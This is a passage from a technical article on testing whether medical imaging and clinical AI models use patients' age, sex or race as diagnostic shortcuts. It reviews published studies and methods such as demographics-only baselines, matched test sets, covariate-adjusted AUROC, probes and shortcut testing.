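A mean error of 3 years is realistic for brain scans under good conditions. Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2025), in *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis*, trained a network to estimate age using scans of 34,918 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its mean error was 2.66 years on people from a scanning centre left out of training, and its estimates had a 0.89 correlation with true age. In three other collections, the error rose to between 5 and 6 years and the correlation fell to between 0.55 and 0.70.

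In the worked example, the best model without the token scores Φ(√((1 + *r*²)/2)), where *r* is the correlation between true and inferred age within each group. These correlations of 0.89, 0.70 and 0.55 give scores of 0.828, 0.806 and 0.790. Even at 0.55, the model gets more than a third of the improvement that the exact age would bring.

The mean error in predicted age can be misleading without the spread of ages. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, report their lowest error, 2.67 years, in a collection of young adults whose ages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 years. Guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of about 2.8 years, so the network had learned very little. The error was higher, 4.46 years, in a collection of people with an average age of 75, but this was a clear improvement on the error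 of about 5.8 years from guessing. *Interpretable Brain Age Prediction Using White Matter Fiber Orientation Distributions* (2026) makes the same point about earlier studies and recommends reporting the error, the correlation and the age range together.

### Age and sex in images

Models can predict a patient's age and sex from pathology slides of many organs. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained networks on 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. The networks predicted sex with a mean AUROC of 0.828 across 19 organs, excluding the breast and organs found in only one sex. They predicted the patient's age group, out of six, with a mean AUROC of 0.733 across 25 organs. Performance varied widely between organs. For sex, the AUROC was 0.970 in the stomach but 0.594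 in the pancreas, and for age it was 0.882 in the breast but 0.545 in the pancreas.

The diagnosis could explain part of this, since some diseases are more common at certain ages. Women aged 20 to 34 made up about 10% of the breast cases, but 30% of a cluster dominated by fibroadenoma, a benign lump. But when the team compared only cases with similar diagnoses, the mean AUROC fell by just 0.010 for sex and 0.022 for age.

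In a stricter version, they also trained the networks on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, and the figure for sex fell to 0.697. But it fell to 0.702 when the groups were random, so nearly all of the drop came from the change in training method. The team's clusters are coarse and all the slides come from one health system, so diagnosis and local practice may explain more than these controls suggest.

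Chest X-rays also reveal age and sex. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that neural networks identified patients' sex almost perfectly in three datasets. In two of those datasets, they also identified almost perfectly whether a patient was older than about 60. Heat maps suggested that the networks used breast tissue and the shoulder blades to identify sex, and bones and joints to identify age.

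Avci and colleagues tested whether networks identify sex in brain scans from the anatomy or from how the scanner made the image. Their networks were 92% to 96% accurate (averaged over the two sexes) on the original scans, and about as accurate on versions that kept the anatomy but suppressed differences between scanners. When given only the scanner's effects, the networks were 71% to 81% accurate. Removing the differences between scanners would therefore leave most of the information about sex in place.

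The networks' accuracy for sex fell sharply, to between 60% and 88%, on collections they had not trained on. This qualifies the earlier finding from chest X-rays that networks can still infer sex at new hospitals. Some of the fall is probably due to age differences, because one collection contains only young adults and the other two contain mostly older people.

These studies all trained networks to predict age or sex, which doesn't show that a diagnostic model would use them. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. The study trained networks to tell Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing using only the scan. In the training data, most of the Alzheimer's scans came from one sex and most of the healthy scans from the other, and the test data had the opposite pattern. The networks did markedly worse than networks whose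 training and test data had a similar mix, which is what we would expect if they had used sex as a shortcut. A masking test would have missed any such reliance, because these networks had no separate input for sex to mask.

The team created the imbalance on purpose, so their experiment shows that a network can learn this shortcut from a scan, but not how often this happens with ordinary data. Their second line of evidence is weaker. The brain regions that became more important under the imbalance tended to be those that a separate network used to identify sex, but both measurements subtract the same baseline, which can create a correlation by itself. After the team allowed for this, the correlation remained significant for only one of the two datasets with a sex imbalance.

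### The earlier evidence from race

Race is a harder case than age or sex because radiologists generally can't recognise it in an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee et al., 2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on outside data.

Looking for an explanation, they found that body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and that a model combining age, sex, disease and build reached only about 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes information about bone density, left the AUROC at about 0.95. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that networks shown only a ninth of the image, from the top third, still scored 0.87 or 0.88, compared with about 0.91 for nearly complete images. Hiding any one part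 of an X-ray is therefore unlikely to hide the patient's race.

The preprint also describes a test of whether a network trained only to detect disease had encoded race. A new last layer predicted race from the network's internal numbers with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the group.

Written notes gave similar results. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes at two American hospitals and trained models to predict whether the patient was Black or White. The best models reached an AUROC of 0.83 at the first hospital and 0.78 at the second. Removing the 25 most predictive remaining words for each race lowered the AUROC at the first hospital only to 0.73. Some of the clues were medical, such as "sickle" (from sickle-cell disease) and "asthma", while others concerned the patient's skin or family, such as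 "bruising" and "husband".

Forty-two doctors who read notes from the first hospital guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. A reviewer's failure to find any trace of race in a redacted note is therefore poor evidence that a model would find none. Age and sex are probably harder to remove from notes than race. Adam and colleagues cite earlier work in which models predicted both easily but had more trouble with race.

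The team also simulated training a model on such notes and biased treatment decisions. They invented a condition that was equally common in Black and White patients, and a treatment that doctors gave less often to Black patients with the condition. They then trained a model to recommend the treatment from the redacted notes and the presence of the condition. The model was not given the patients' race, but it reproduced about a third of the treatment gap. When the gap was 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by about 3 points between Black and White patients, and when it was 30 points, they differed by nearly 10.

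### Counter-evidence from heart ultrasound

A network that predicts race may be using another characteristic that differs between the groups. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ultrasound videos of the heart from two American health systems. The networks predicted age and sex well, but did much worse at predicting race. With the standard view of the heart from one hospital, the AUROC was 0.84 for sex and between 0.54 and 0.60 for race.

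The team then varied how strongly race was linked to sex in the data. When White and non-White patients included equal shares of men, the AUROC for race was 0.57. It rose to about 0.84, roughly what the network achieved for sex itself, as they moved towards a dataset in which every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. Linking race to age in the same way raised it to about 0.85. Changing the racial mix barely affected how well the networks predicted age or sex. A simple model that used the patients' other illnesses instead of video predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62.

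Duffy and colleagues conclude that confounders could account for most of their models' apparent ability to predict race. I find this convincing for heart ultrasound, but it doesn't overturn the X-ray results, where the confounders that Gichoya and colleagues measured explained far less of the performance. Neither team could measure every difference between the racial groups.

The ultrasound experiment strengthens the concern about masking age and sex. The network received only a video, yet it scored about 0.85 on a label it could otherwise barely predict, because the label had become almost a stand-in for age. The same could happen with a disease that is much more common in older patients, and masking a typed-in age would not reveal it.

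### Other false passes

A model can also pass a masking test wrongly for reasons that have nothing to do with images.

- The inputs may be redundant. Suppose the model in the worked example gives a weight of 0.5 to the age token and 0.5 to the age in the scan. Setting the token to the average lowers its AUROC only from 0.838 to 0.823, although age contributes far more than that in total. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem, which is that correlated inputs share information, so we can't easily assign importance to either one. Ordinary measurements can be redundant with demographics too. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.
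- Words may be left over. A tester who deletes "72-year-old man" from a note may leave "prostate", "his wife" or "retired in 2015".
- Software may fill in the blank. Some systems estimate missing values from the other fields before the data reach the model. If the tester deletes the age and the software replaces it with a good estimate, the model has lost very little.
- The test patients may be too similar. If they are all between 70 and 75, the stated age can hardly change their order, and hiding it will have almost no effect on the AUROC. The same model could rely heavily on age when a clinic uses it on adults of all ages.
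- The effects may cancel in the average. Suppose a clinic uses the first model from the worked example, but age predicts the disease there only in women. Hiding age lowers the AUROC among women from 0.841 to 0.760. Among men, age was only adding noise, so hiding it raises the AUROC from 0.691 to 0.760. The average of the two figures falls by just 0.006.

### False alarms

A large drop can also be misleading, because a model may need the patient's age to interpret another measurement. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model compares each patient's reading with what is usual at that age. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here because it improves the prediction but does not predict the disease on its own.

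Suppose the blood pressure reading is the sum of a disease effect, which works like the signal in the earlier example, and an age effect, which has a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution in ill and healthy people. A model that subtracts the age effect has an AUROC of 0.760. If a tester replaces every patient's age with the average, the age effect stays in the reading as noise and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/√4) = 0.691. If the tester shuffles the ages instead, the AUROC falls to 0.658. The first drop, 0.069, is nearly as large as the 0.081 drop for the model that used age to guess who was ill.

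This model relies on the age entry, but not as a shortcut, because it doesn't give older people higher scores than younger people with the same disease effect. Hiding age would raise older people's scores relative to those of younger people, and more healthy older patients would get false alarms. Comparing patients of the same age distinguishes this model from the one that used age as a risk factor. This model's performance stays at 0.760, while the other's falls from 0.841 to 0.760. Haufe and colleagues list shuffling and counterfactual swaps among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, so switching to one of those wouldn't avoid the problem.

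Shuffling can make a model appear to rely on age when it barely does, because it creates patients unlike any in the training data, as Hooker and Mentch showed. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three ways of restricting the shuffling to keep the altered records closer to real ones, and reports that they identify important inputs far more reliably. Missingness bias, which can arise when a blank input is unlike the training data, can have a similar effect.

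A model's internal numbers can reveal age even when the model doesn't rely on it, so a tester who knows that models can infer age may wrongly suspect a model whose numbers reveal it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that an internal representation containing only features needed for the diagnosis can still reveal a patient's group, because the disease is more common in that group or looks different in it. In the worked example, a model that uses only the disease signal has no access to age. Yet if half the patients are ill, the signal has a correlation of 0.2 with age, because ill patients tend to be older and to have a stronger signal.

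## Comparing with a demographics-only model and testing on matched patients

When a scan reveals a patient's age, testers can't fully hide it from the model, but they can measure how much it could have helped. They can check how well age and sex alone predict the disease in the same data, and test the full model on ill and healthy patients with the same mix of ages and sexes. Neither check changes the model or its input, so an outsider can run both with only the model's score for each test patient and the patient's diagnosis, age and sex.

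### How well age and sex do alone

A **demographics-only baseline** is a simple model that predicts the disease from age and sex. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Take the full model's training patients and keep only their ages, sexes and diagnoses. (An outsider without the training data can fit the baseline on half of the test patients and use the other half for the comparison.)
2. Fit a small model, such as a logistic regression, that lets the risk rise and fall with age and lets the pattern differ between men and women.
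3. Score the same test patients with the baseline and the full model, and use the paired bootstrap to get an interval for the difference in AUROC.
4. Fit another model on age, sex and the full model's score, using patients the full model didn't train on. Its advantage over the baseline is what the scan adds to age and sex.

The second step matters because a crude baseline makes the full model look better than it is. If a disease mostly affects infants and the very old, a baseline that is linear in age may score close to 0.5, even though age predicts the disease well.

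In the invented hospital where 30% of older and 5% of younger patients are ill, ranking every older patient above every younger one gives an AUROC of 0.72. The X-ray alone scored 0.87, and the full model scored 0.92. The full model's AUROC can't be divided into a share from age and a share from the X-ray. Age alone scores 0.22 above guessing (0.5) and the X-ray alone scores 0.37 above it, which add up to 0.59, but the full model scores only 0.42 above guessing.

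Comparing a model with a baseline can change how we interpret a high score. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one night's sleep recording to predict which of 939 conditions a person would develop in the next six years. They report the C-index, a measure similar to AUROC for diseases that appear over time. It is the chance that the model gives the higher score to whichever of two people falls ill sooner. For 188 conditions, the C-index was at least 0.75 in both groups of test patients.

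But the model also received each person's age, sex and body-mass index (BMI). The team tested whether the sleep recording improved on those three facts, and it did for 133 of the 188 conditions. For the other 55, the high score isn't good evidence that the recording helped. For another 119 conditions, the model missed the 0.75 mark but beat a demographics-only model by at least 0.03 in both groups, so a reader who looked only for high scores would have overlooked them.

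The gap is smaller for eye photographs. *A Disease-specific Retinal Aging Biomarker for Predicting Progression* (2026) predicts who will develop late macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Using an age estimated from the retina, the model had a C-index of 0.888. The same kind of model scored 0.836 with the patient's actual age instead, so most of the performance didn't depend on the estimate. A version that used both the actual age and the difference between the two ages scored only 0.843. This is odd because those two numbers add up to the estimated age, and it suggests that part of the gain depends on how the team fitted the models.

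### Building a matched test set

The baseline shows how much age and sex could contribute, but the full model may not use them. A **matched test set** comes closer to testing that, because it contains ill and healthy patients with the same mix of ages and sexes:

1. For each ill test patient, find a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Use each healthy patient once, and leave out ill patients who have no match.
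2. Check the balance by comparing the two groups' ages and sexes, then run the demographics-only baseline on the matched set. It should score about 0.5.
3. Build a second set with the same ill patients and an equal number of healthy patients drawn at random.
4. Run the unchanged model on both sets and compare the AUROCs. The random set shows whether a drop comes from the matching or just from having fewer patients.

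When matching only on age and sex, excluding unmatched healthy patients is usually acceptable because most test sets have far more of them than necessary. The number excluded grows quickly with more traits. Six yes-or-no symptoms make up to 64 combinations, and each needs both ill and healthy patients of each sex in every age band.

In *Early Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Retinal OCT Images*, Turkan, Tek and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in cross-sectional scans of the retina taken up to four years before diagnosis. They matched healthy people to patients by age, sex and imaging visit. Their best network had an AUROC of 0.62, and 0.65 with a second set of matched controls. But they had only 28 usable scans from 19 patients with the disease. By the standard-error formula used earlier for the brain scans, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.48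 to 0.77, so the study can't distinguish a weak signal from none. The team also picked this network as the best of several.

Half the patients in a matched set are ill, so average precision and calibration measured on it are poor estimates of their values in a clinic where 3% of patients are ill.

### Comparing only patients of the same age and sex

Even after matching, an ordinary AUROC compares each ill patient with every healthy one, including people of very different ages. If the model gives older people higher scores whether or not they are ill, these comparisons add noise. The model in the previous section that added the age token to the disease signal would score 0.691 on an age-matched test set, but 0.760 if testers compared only patients of the same age. In *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, Janes and Pepe therefore conclude that testers must still adjust for the matching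 traits.

Their method of adjustment also works without matching. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ill patients a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, set a separate threshold for each age, so that the false-alarm rate is the same at every age. The area under this adjusted curve is the chance that an ill patient outscores a healthy patient of the same age. With separate groups, it is a weighted average:

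Adjusted AUROC = Σ (group's share of all ill patients) × (AUROC within the group)

In the invented hospital, the AUROC is 0.87 both among older patients and among younger ones, so the adjusted figure is also 0.87. The overall figure of 0.92 is higher because it includes the help the model gets from age.

The method doesn't need age bands. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, describe a version that keeps age as a number:

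1. Among healthy patients only, fit a formula that predicts the model's score from age and sex.
2. For each ill patient, use the formula to estimate the share of healthy people of the same age and sex whom that patient outscores.
3. Average these shares to get the adjusted AUROC, and bootstrap whole patients to get its interval.

This uses every patient but depends on the formula being roughly right. Janes and colleagues also point out that doctors don't have to pick the ill person out of a pair, so they prefer to report how many ill patients the test catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Janes and Pepe did this for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer that rises with age. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of healthy men at each age, the test caught 27% of the men who later developed cancer.

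Adjusting for age can show that a model's good score came mostly from age. In one of Janes and Pepe's examples, a marker and a patient trait both predict a disease and have a correlation of 0.9. Their figures imply an AUROC of 0.86 for the marker alone, the trait alone and the two together. Among patients with the same value of the trait, the marker's AUROC is only 0.60.

Studies of heart tracings now often publish results by age. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) reports these figures:

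| Age | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18–59 | 2,124 | 0.835 |
| 60–69 | 1,318 | 0.818 |
| 70–79 | 1,154 | 0.790 |
| 80 and over | 846 | 0.760 |

Weighting by the number of patients gives an average of 0.81. The correct weights are the numbers of ill patients, and using them would lower the average a little if older people are ill more often. Any average of these four values must lie between 0.760 and 0.835, so the model detects something besides broad age group. But the youngest band spans 42 years, so age could still help within it. The AUROC was 0.818 among women and 0.829 among men.

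Such tables are worth checking against the text. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) describes a steady decline in AUROC with age in most categories, but four of the five AUROCs it reports are higher for people aged 50 to 64 than for people under 50. Other fields publish fewer breakdowns of this kind. According to *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026), few studies of Parkinson's disease and speech analyse sex, those that do disagree about its effect on accuracy, and most report only overall performance. Since a voice usually reveals the speaker's sex, readers can't tell how much of that performance depends on sex.

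Some papers also use a "marginal" AUROC, which is easy to confuse with the AUROC within a group. *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the ill patients of one group with healthy patients from all groups. In the invented hospital, this measure would be 0.93 for older patients and 0.81 for younger ones, although the model separates ill from healthy equally well in both groups. The gap shows that the model ranks one group higher, but the measure doesn't remove age's contribution to the AUROC.

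### A fracture model that passed on age and sex

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran both checks in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, about 3% of which came from patients with a fracture. A network already trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a simple model predicted fracture from a condensed version of the list with an AUROC of 0.78.

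A model with no image did just as well, scoring 0.79 from five patient traits: age, sex, BMI, pain and a recent fall. A third model scored 0.89 from facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Adding the X-ray to those facts did not improve the score.

The team then built matched test sets. To match on many traits at once, they used Gower's distance, which puts numbers and categories on a common scale and averages the differences between two patients. They paired each fracture X-ray with the closest remaining one without a fracture. The preprint, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), also gives the number of false alarms in each set:

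| How the team chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC (95% interval) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 128 of 204 |

All four sets include the same 207 fracture X-rays. The full test set had 5,970 X-rays, so matching discarded about 93% of them. Yet the interval widened only from 0.07 to 0.10, because the small number of fractures already limited its precision.

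Matching only on age and sex lowered the AUROC by 0.01, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model passed. After the fullest matching, the model did no better than guessing. Matching on pain and falls also evened out the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners, which may explain part of the drop. The hospital may have sent patients with different symptoms to different machines, and a network could identify the scanner model from an X-ray with an AUROC of 1.00.

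The false-alarm rate is an earlier warning sign than the AUROC. When the team matched patients on age and sex, false alarms rose from 23% to 34% of X-rays without a fracture. Part of that rise came from a slightly lower threshold in the matched set, which also caught six more fractures.

Beating a baseline wouldn't have shown that this model detects fractures either. Adding the X-ray to the five patient traits raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86, but the gain more likely came from signs of the scanner and other hospital variables that the baseline lacked.

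Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who treats the model's score and the patient's traits as independent evidence. This doctor reached 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and traits together. The small loss comes from the double counting described earlier.

The figure of 0.52 may slightly understate the model's performance. It includes comparisons between patients with different traits and scanners, the error Janes and Pepe warn about. A fairer measure would be how often each fracture X-ray scored higher than its own match. The model was also weak to begin with. It trained on only 572 fracture X-rays, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and software had inferred the diagnoses from radiologists' notes.

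A stronger model did much better on a similar test. Gale and colleagues had trained it on emergency patients in Adelaide, with about twice as many X-rays, a fracture rate of 12% and partly hand-checked labels. It cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. This test was easier to pass because fewer traits were available for matching. Still, an unmeasured shortcut would have to separate fracture cases from controls almost perfectly to produce 0.99 by itself, and cropping removes many of the clues at the edges of an X-ray.

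### COVID-19 in the voice

During the pandemic, many teams tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing and speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers reporting that this could work, 44 of them with performance above 0.90. They collected recordings from 67,842 people in England with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom tested positive. On a random split of the data, their best model had an AUROC of 0.846 using recordings of people reading one sentence.

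Most of the infected volunteers came through the national testing service, which mainly tested people because they had symptoms. The study also recruited from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a larger share of those volunteers were uninfected. This created **recruitment bias**, which occurs when joining a study depends on both the disease and another trait (as in the earlier geriatric ward example). The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the volunteers, but it would have been about 0.15 in a random sample of the public with 2% infected.

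An invented example shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose that 90% of a study's infected recruits have symptoms, compared with 20% of the uninfected. Predicting infection from symptoms alone then gives an AUROC of 0.85. If 65% of infected people in the general public have symptoms, and the uninfected rate is still 20%, the AUROC falls to about 0.73. The bias also inflates the score of a model that can detect the sound of a cough or a blocked nose.

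To remove this help, Coppock and colleagues balanced the numbers of infected and uninfected people within every combination of recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six symptom and health items, including cough, sore throat and asthma. The matched test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, and the model's AUROC on it was 0.619. This model was trained on a different selection of volunteers from the one that scored 0.846, but training on matched people raised the AUROC only to 0.635. The team also calculated the AUROC within the matched groups and found it consistent with 0.62 throughout, so pooling different kinds of people doesn't explain the low figure.

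They also compared the audio model with a simple alternative, using a test set that imitated the general public:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 |
| Symptoms, age, gender and other questionnaire answers | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

The questionnaire model's lead was larger on another team's data, 0.81 to 0.68. In the first comparison, adding audio to the questionnaire raised the score by a statistically significant 0.030, but whether this made screening more useful depended on how common the infection was and how undesirable it was to isolate healthy people.

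We can't tell how much of the drop from 0.846 to 0.619 came from age and gender, because the team matched on all the variables at once. To measure the effect of those two, a tester should match on them first and add symptoms afterwards, as the fracture study did. Coppock and colleagues describe an earlier dataset where this order would have mattered. Ages and genders were roughly balanced, but 84% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of the uninfected, so matching on age and gender alone would hardly have changed the result.

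### Unmeasured traits and discarded signal

Matching controls only for recorded traits. After matching, Coppock and colleagues tested whether the remaining AUROC of 0.62 came from the infection or from something else, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. In one experiment, they replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should have removed any sound unique to COVID-19. A simpler model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They take this as inconclusive evidence of unmeasured confounders.

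Matching can also remove real signal. When age is a legitimate predictor, the model's AUROC on matched patients will be lower than its AUROC in the clinic, so testers should report both the matched and unmatched results.

The problem is worse when the disease causes the trait used for matching. COVID-19 causes coughing, so a model that detects a cough has detected a real effect of the infection, but matching on cough keeps this from counting toward the model's measured accuracy. Coppock and colleagues had a good reason to match on cough anyway. People can report their own coughs, so a recording is useful only if it reveals something more.

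That reason doesn't always apply. Doctors may mark a hip X-ray as a priority because the leg looks shortened and turned outward, a classic sign of a fracture. Matching on priority then makes the two groups more alike in that sign, so a model that learned to detect it would score lower. The score of a model that detects the break in the bone would fall much less. Before matching on a trait, testers should ask whether the disease could have caused it. If so, they should report the result with and without matching on that trait.

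## Testing for age and sex that the model infers from the image

Matching shows how much of a model's performance depends on age and sex differences between ill and healthy patients, but not whether the model infers a patient's age from the scan and uses it in the diagnosis. To investigate that, testers have to examine the numbers the model computes internally or train new versions of it, and most of these tests need the developer's cooperation.

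### What a probe can find

A typical image model turns an X-ray into about a thousand numbers, called features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. A **probe** is a small model that tries to read something else, such as the patient's age, from the same features:

1. Run the diagnostic model on patients of known age and sex, and save the features.
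2. Train the probe (usually a single layer) to predict age or sex from them, leaving the diagnostic model unchanged.
3. Measure how well the probe does on other patients.

If a probe can predict a patient's sex from a model's features, those features encode sex, but this doesn't show that the diagnosis relies on sex, even if it depends on the same features. For example, suppose a model diagnoses disease from the sum of two features, *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ reveals the patient's sex. A probe can then identify sex perfectly, even though men and women with the same sum get the same diagnosis.

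Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how easily a probe succeeds. Gichoya and colleagues had used one to argue that disease models risk relying on race. Glocker's team applied the same kind of probe to four networks, two of which had never seen a medical image:

| Network | AUROC for White patients | AUROC for Asian patients | AUROC for Black patients |
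|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The results for sex were similar, with the probe scoring above 0.90 on both the photograph network and the disease networks. A network that has only seen everyday photographs can't have learned to use sex to diagnose disease, so the probe must have picked up information that survives almost any processing of the image. A probe's score on a disease network should therefore be compared with its score on a network without medical training, rather than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

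The probe's error for age also has to be compared with reference values. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) estimated age from the features of a network trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age, but estimates from its features achieved only about a quarter of the age-trained network's improvement over guessing.

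Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the probe fails to predict the attribute, the model probably doesn't use it, but a successful prediction doesn't show whether the model uses it. Even a failure isn't conclusive, because a single-layer probe can miss information that depends on complicated combinations of features.

### Looking at where the information lies

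Glocker and colleagues added three tests to the probe. In one, they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease rates. Before resampling, the model wrongly labeled 23% of Black patients with a finding in the CheXpert X-rays as "no finding", compared with 20% of White patients. Afterwards, the rate was 20% for both. But the model still detected only 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients, so the mix of test patients explained only part of the differences between the groups.

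A network trained to predict disease, sex and race together had an AUROC for disease within about 0.01 of the ordinary network's. Either sex and race don't help with the diagnosis, or the ordinary network was already inferring them from the image. The probes make the second explanation less likely, because they identified sex and race from the ordinary network's features considerably less well than the combined network did, with an average AUROC about 0.07 lower for sex and 0.17 lower for race.

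The third test used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which patients' features vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the ordinary network, the first direction separated ill from healthy patients, and men and women had similar distributions along it. In the combined network, the first direction separated men from women and the second separated ill from healthy patients. Men and women still overlapped along the second direction, which suggests that the network stored sex separately from disease.

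Graphs of this kind can miss small effects. Glocker and colleagues saw no pattern by sex in the combined network's disease scores, but they found significant differences when they compared the two distributions statistically. They therefore recommend using such graphs alongside an analysis of performance in each group.

Age is harder to examine this way. Younger patients clustered on the healthy side in both the features and the final scores, which the team found unsurprising because age is strongly linked to disease. For the same reason, a model that detected only disease would produce this pattern. Testers can learn more by plotting only the healthy patients and checking whether their scores still rise with age.

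### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues developed a test that changes how strongly a network encodes age, then checks whether its fairness changes too. They call it shortcut testing, or ShorT:

1. Add a second output layer that predicts the patient's age from the same features as the diagnosis.
2. Choose a number, λ, that controls how the age layer influences the rest of the network during training.
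3. Train many networks with different values of λ. Brown and colleagues used 25 values and five random starting points for each, which made 125 networks.
4. Freeze each network and measure how well a probe can read age from its features.
5. Measure how much each network's error rates change with age.
6. Check whether the networks that encode less age information are also fairer.

During training, the shared part of the network changes so as to reduce this total:

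disease loss + λ × age loss

Setting λ to 0 gives an ordinary diagnostic network. A positive λ rewards features that help predict age, while a negative λ, called gradient reversal, rewards features that make age harder to predict. Whatever the value of λ, the new age layer trains to predict age as accurately as possible.

In step 5, Brown and colleagues fit one curve to the chance of a positive result at each age among ill patients, and another among healthy patients. Their measure of unfairness, called **separation**, is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether they rise or fall. A steepness of 0.02 means the odds of a positive result change by about 22% for each decade of age (*e*^0.2 = 1.22). At that steepness, a model that detects 80% of cases at one age would detect about 77% or 83% in patients ten years older, depending on whether the curve for ill patients falls or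 rises.

Step 6 uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is negative if networks with a larger age error tend to have less separation, in other words if hiding age makes them fairer. Brown and colleagues treat a significant negative correlation as evidence of a shortcut. (The sign depends on the scale. In their test of race and enlarged hearts, they measured encoding by AUROC, so the shortcut appeared as a positive correlation of 0.469.)

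They ran the test on effusion in chest X-rays from the NIH. They then repeated it after removing some patients to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker:

| Training data | Difference in average age, ill minus healthy | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Skewed by age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced by age | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

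The correlation was strongest where the team had created a strong age link and absent where they had removed it, as expected if the test works. In the skewed data, gradient reversal roughly halved the separation with only a slight loss of performance.

The same experiment shows most clearly that a probe can't replace this test. Brown and colleagues selected networks from whose features a probe could predict age about equally well, with an error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The networks trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, which means the odds of a positive result changed by about 1.6% per decade of age. Those trained on skewed data had an average separation of 0.0384, or a change of about 47% per decade.

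### The acne case

Brown and colleagues also tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The model's features encoded age strongly: a probe predicted age from them with an error of 9.58 years, compared with 7.32 for a network trained to predict age and 13.29 for guessing. The model was also much less likely to recognise acne in older patients.

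Changing how strongly the networks encoded age had no clear effect on separation (correlation −0.177, *p* = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut probably explains most of the unequal performance. For example, acne may look different in older people, or the training data may contain too few older patients with acne or less accurate diagnoses for them.

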